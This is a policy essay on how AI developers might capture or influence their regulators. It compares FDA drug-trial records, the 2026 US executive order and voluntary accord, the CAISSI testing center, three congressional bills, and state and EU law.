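Public resignations are easy to count, but we can learn very little from them about how many people have quietly changed their minds. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 safety researchers think it is moving too fast, and two years later only 20 of its 100 do. Perhaps 20 of the doubters resigned and the company replaced them with people who had no doubts, or perhaps nobody left and 20 doubters came to agree with the company. The first case might produce several angry resignation letters and the second none, but only in the second did working for the company change anyone's judgement.

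A company with no public resignations might therefore have no serious problems, or it might have won over everyone who would have complained. Some of the 20 may have stopped worrying because they saw good evidence that the company's safeguards worked, not because they were captured.

Mrinank Sharma, who led AI safety research at Anthropic, described some of this pressure in his resignation letter in early 2026. According to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*, he wrote that people there constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", and that he had seen this in himself as well as in the organization. But Sharma noticed the pressure and left, and someone who had given in to it completely would have no reason to write such a letter.

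Measuring unannounced changes of mind would require following the same people over time. An outside group could confidentially ask new safety researchers at several developers how likely they think a catastrophe is and what test result would make them recommend delaying a release. It would ask them again every year, including after they left, and put the same questions to similar researchers at universities and nonprofits. If only the developers' employees came to need increasingly strong evidence before recommending a delay, their jobs would be the likely cause.

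Even if developers refuse to cooperate, researchers could learn something about the influence of money. Many employees list the months when they started and left a job on public profiles, and former staff can say when their shares vested. If safety researchers tend to resign just after their shares vest, some were probably waiting for the money.

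## Laws and official records on the missing licensing regulator

Outsiders can often look up when someone left a job at an AI company, but not which tests that person ran there or what the results were. Outside researchers who study drugs have better records, because a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must give the FDA the results of all its main trials, including the failures. These researchers have used the agency's files to find out what medical journals left out.

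### What a regulator's files revealed

The best-known case concerns antidepressants. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with the articles that later appeared about them. The trials covered 12 drugs and 12,564 patients. *Reporting bias in medical research* gives the counts:

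| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as negative or questionable | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

According to the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94 percent) succeeded, but according to the FDA's files, 38 of 74 did (51 percent). The published trials also made the drugs look 32 percent more effective than the FDA's files did.

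Nobody could have worked this out from the articles, because the missing trials didn't appear in the journals and the 11 misleading articles looked like reports of successful trials. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which adds 31 trials of newer drugs, describes how a failed trial could be published as a success. Some authors left out unfavorable outcomes, and others replaced the main outcome with a secondary one that had gone better. Readers can't spot the swap unless they know what the trial was designed to measure. The FDA knows because companies must register trials with the agency in advance if they want to use them to win approval.

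Reporting has improved since then. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 unsuccessful trials (47 percent), up from 11 percent for the older drugs. The articles overstated the drugs' benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10. But for one of the drugs, vilazodone, journals published both successful trials and none of the five unsuccessful ones. Three of those five tested only doses below the 40 milligrams that worked in the other two, which may be why they failed, but doctors who relied on journals would not have known about the failures.

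The FDA's files are also incomplete, because they leave out trials that companies ran after approval. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* reports that when the FDA was asked for its records on six antidepressants, it did not disclose the average change in patients' scores for nine trials that had failed to show a significant benefit. The files also don't help doctors until someone reads them, and the FDA had approved most of the drugs in the 2008 study at least ten years before it was published.

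No public body holds a comparable file on AI models.

### What the power to refuse attracts

Companies have a reason to influence an agency that can keep their products off the market, and its budget is an obvious way to do so. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay the FDA to review their applications, and in return the agency promises to decide most of them by a deadline. The fees now cover about two thirds of its spending on drug review. Every five years, the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry before Congress renews the law, so the companies help set the terms on which the agency reviews their drugs.

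A company pays the same fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the fee does not directly reward leniency. The deadlines may do more harm than the fees. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and withdrawals are rare, so the true figure could be quite different. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that quicker reviews had saved more years of life, by getting good drugs to patients sooner, than were lost to unsafe drugs. The fees may therefore have been worth having even if some decisions were rushed.

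The other familiar worry is that regulators leave to work for the industry they oversaw. Bien and Prasad (2016), in *Future jobs of US Food and Drug Administration's hematology-oncology medical reviewers*, traced 26 cancer and blood specialists who had left the agency and found that 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies. This shows that reviewers can find work in the industry, but not that anyone approved a drug in the hope of a job.

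*The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) covers 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who hope to join a private firm might go easy on defendants to win favor, or be tough on them to demonstrate their skill. The study measured toughness by outcomes such as how much of investors' losses the agency recovered and whether it named the chief executive as a defendant. On average, the lawyers who later left for private law firms had been tougher. In some groups they had been less tough, including among lawyers who joined firms that defended clients against the SEC.

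The average result makes sense, because a law firm wants people who can win cases and is not itself the defendant. But an AI developer may hire a government tester who has examined its own models. It might still want someone who had found serious flaws, since it needs its models tested thoroughly before release, but it would have less reason to want someone who had told the public about those flaws. The SEC study is therefore a good argument against banning all job moves, but weak evidence that moves from government testing to AI developers will be harmless.

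Job moves can also help outside research. Erick Turner reviewed drugs at the FDA before moving to a university and a veterans' hospital, so he knew what the agency's files contained.

### What the US government can do without a license

No federal law requires an AI developer to get approval before it releases a model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary review instead. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under Section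 3(c), none of this authorizes a mandatory license or permit.

The review is much narrower than drug approval. It concerns hacking, so it might not flag a model that deceived its users. The government receives the model, but the order gives it no right to the tests the developer has already run. Its access comes with nondisclosure terms, and its own benchmarking is secret. Even after a thorough review, outsiders could not make the kind of comparison with the developer's published papers that Turner and colleagues made for the antidepressant trials. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that major developers might decline to take part and that the review period might be too short to find the risks.

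The government seems to have gone further than the order. CNBC reported in July, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the administration was deciding which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the first users themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. CNBC relied on two unnamed people for the main claim, and a White House official told it that the government does not approve private companies' releases. The White House also calls participation voluntary, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

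The two accounts are compatible if the government lets the company decide on the release but chooses who receives the model first. A request may also be hard to refuse. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, and a developer that knows this can happen has a strong reason to comply voluntarily.

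The government has not published its framework for the review. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that only a select group of companies would know the details. In September, advocates asked Trump to release the framework in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). It was still secret in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

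That label describes the effect on developers better than it describes the law. A company that needs the government's agreement before supplying its first customers is in much the same position as one that needs a permit. But an applicant for a drug license can read the criteria and challenge a refusal in court, whereas the order, under section 5(c), creates no enforceable rights. The United States therefore has some of a licensing regulator's power, but few of the rules that usually limit that power and no public file.

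### The accord and the testing center

On September 29, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of several technology companies, including leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports. They had already taken or promised some of these measures. The accord allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee it.

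In early December, the companies put dates on their promises. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have their board committees meet by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies will also hire the auditors themselves, as Gujarat's plants did under the old audit system.

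The Commerce Department's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center had no permanent leader in November, after one director lost the job within days of starting in April and the next resigned after a few months. It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why.

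Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a similar account in October, that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Trump's science adviser and national cyber director. Both accounts depend on unnamed sources. Some people quoted in the Associated Press report feared that the White House or the industry would water down the center's findings, while others thought that moving closer to the president might bring the center more money and attention.

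OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. We can't tell from the request whether OpenAI expects the center to be lenient or wants competent testers and the public confidence they could bring. If the center published its results, outsiders would have a way to judge, because they could see whether it ever criticized OpenAI's models.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI that members of Congress had in early December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

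| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Schiff | Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| Control over release | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block one | Every advanced model needs approval | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

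Only MONITOR would create a licensing regulator in the strict sense. The SAFE AI Act might still be tougher, because its evaluators would also test models before a company used them internally. Its regulator could limit how fast a developer's models improve, and developers would be liable for some of the harm their models caused to others. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties.

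The SAFE AI Act would expose government evaluators to capture. They would run the same risk as resident inspectors at nuclear plants and might also hope for jobs with developers. The other two bills would instead expose the verification organizations, unless the regulator assigned them and set their fees.

None of the powers in the table would give independent researchers a file like the FDA's. To provide one, a law would have to require developers to register important safety tests in advance and submit every result for eventual publication. An evaluator's verdict that a model passed is much less useful to other researchers than a list of all the tests, including the ones it failed.

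### State and European law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Both laws also cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, which Executive Order 14409 barely addresses. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* describes critics' complaints that the laws let developers decide which safeguards to adopt and give the states no way to check in advance whether developers keep their promises. A researcher can therefore compare a company's published plan only with the incidents that the company reports.

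The European Union's AI Act goes further. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them for serious risks and keep technical records, which the European Commission can demand. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to test the models itself and to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The Commission could accumulate useful evidence this way, but it has to keep trade secrets confidential, so independent researchers may see little of it.

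### Influence before the rules exist

Companies can try to influence regulation before a regulator exists. In the 2024 interviews by Wei and colleagues, 15 of the 17 experts raised agenda-setting, in which companies steer attention toward some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. Seven each mentioned the companies' status and their influence on the media.

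None of these needs a licensing regulator, and the ten experts who named academic research shared the concern of the critics who cite the drug and energy cases. But the figures are counts of how many experts thought of each channel, not measures of how much it achieves. An expert may have mentioned lobbying because it is easy to see. The interviews also took place more than two years before the executive order and the accord, so they can't be evidence of who influenced either.

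In 2026, Birhane and colleagues classified the influence described in 100 news articles into 27 mechanisms. The list is useful for investigators, who might otherwise look only at donations and lobbying. It doesn't show how common each mechanism is, because reporters are more likely to cover a lawsuit or an angry resignation than a friendly conversation that persuades an official to adopt a company's view. Articles about lobbying also tend to establish only that a company tried to influence officials. To estimate how often companies succeed, researchers would need to include failed attempts.

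Successive drafts of the same law would be better evidence. Researchers could list what companies, unions, universities and safety groups asked for, then check whose requests made it into the next version. There is already plenty to compare. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a House draft from June, has a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection, and the revised FRONTIER Act could be compared with its earlier version. A change that only companies requested would be more suspicious than one that several groups wanted, although lawmakers sometimes accept an industry's suggestion because it is right.

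### Capture by industry and control by politicians

The history of the executive order shows how hard it can be to tell who influenced whom. Newsday reported that in May Trump cancelled a signing event with technology executives because he disliked the text, and that he said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The version he signed in June had a voluntary review of 30 days, down from 90 in the earlier version. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling this "the AI industry's latest victory".

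The companies had campaigned against heavier oversight, and their efforts may have led to the change, which suited them. But Trump had his own reason for wanting a lighter order, and several companies had planned to send executives to the event he cancelled. Carpenter and Moss would ask for evidence that the industry's deliberate efforts caused the change, and the public record contains little.

Within weeks the companies had less to celebrate. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes an industry that had relied heavily on Trump's hands-off approach and was shaken by the change. The proposed vetting system had left some in the industry longing for Biden-style regulation. The system would let officials choose the companies' customers, which an industry that had captured the government would be unlikely to arrange.

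Capture by industry and control by politicians can do similar damage. Suppose CAISSI finds that a new American model helps criminals break into hospitals. The developer might want to bury the report to protect sales, and a president might want to because he has boasted that America leads the world in AI. Hospitals would be equally badly informed. Limits on job moves and industry money would help against the developer but not the president. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish would help against both.

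To tell capture from political control, researchers could look at cases in which the companies and the administration want different things. Capture would be the better explanation if officials usually gave way when companies objected, and political control would be if a company's treatment depended more on its relations with the president than on what its models could do. The order to suspend Anthropic's model is one such case. The model's hacking abilities could have justified the order, but without published criteria or test results, outsiders can't check whether a rival's equally capable model would also have been suspended.

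Companies can read public rules and comply with them, but when rules are secret and officials can change them, companies have more reason to cultivate the officials. At the White House lunch on the day of the accord, Nvidia's Jensen Huang sat on one side of Trump and Musk on the other. The seating doesn't show that either man gained anything, but an informal system makes that kind of access more valuable.

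### What a licensing law would close and reopen

Some forms of regulatory capture are harder without a licensing regulator. AI developers pay no review fees, so no agency depends on them for its budget. No official has to approve a model by a certain date. Developers also have no application to fill with favorable studies. But the informal review in the United States has already brought back part of the problem, because officials can do a company a favor by giving it earlier or wider access to customers.

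Companies now direct much of the influence they would otherwise aim at a regulator toward evaluators and lawmakers. Under the accord, developers will pay auditors who do some of a regulator's work. Evaluators who work inside a developer, such as those at OpenAI, need its consent to be there. CAISSI employees can still hope for jobs at developers, and its small staff, which has no permanent director, is poorly placed to resist pressure. Money can also go directly to election campaigns. Hashim and colleagues cite Irwin's finding that AI spending on the 2028 elections will far exceed what AI interests spent on the 2026 midterms.

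A licensing law would move some of this influence back to a public agency. It would probably bring fees or a fight over the budget, deadlines, and reviewers whose experience developers would pay well for. It might also suit the largest developers, as Stigler's theory predicts. The maker of an open-weight model could not recall copies already downloaded if the regulator later reversed its decision.

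The law could create records that are useful even if the regulator is too friendly to companies. The FDA approved all 12 antidepressants in the study by Turner and colleagues, but its files still included the failed trials. A company that wins over a reviewer may get its approval, but it can't easily remove trials it had to register before it knew the results. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* adds that regulatory review leaves companies less room to manipulate the analysis.

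Congress could try to get the same records without a license by ordering developers to publish their tests. It tried this with drugs in a 2007 law that requires the sponsors of many clinical trials, universities as well as companies, to post their results on a public website, usually within a year. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 41 percent had reported on time and 64 percent had reported at all, and the government had not yet fined anyone.

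A company applying for a license has its own reason to submit a complete file, because gaps can delay the sale. A disclosure law with no licensing requirement would need fines large enough to worry a developer that can spend billions of dollars on one model, and an agency willing to impose them.
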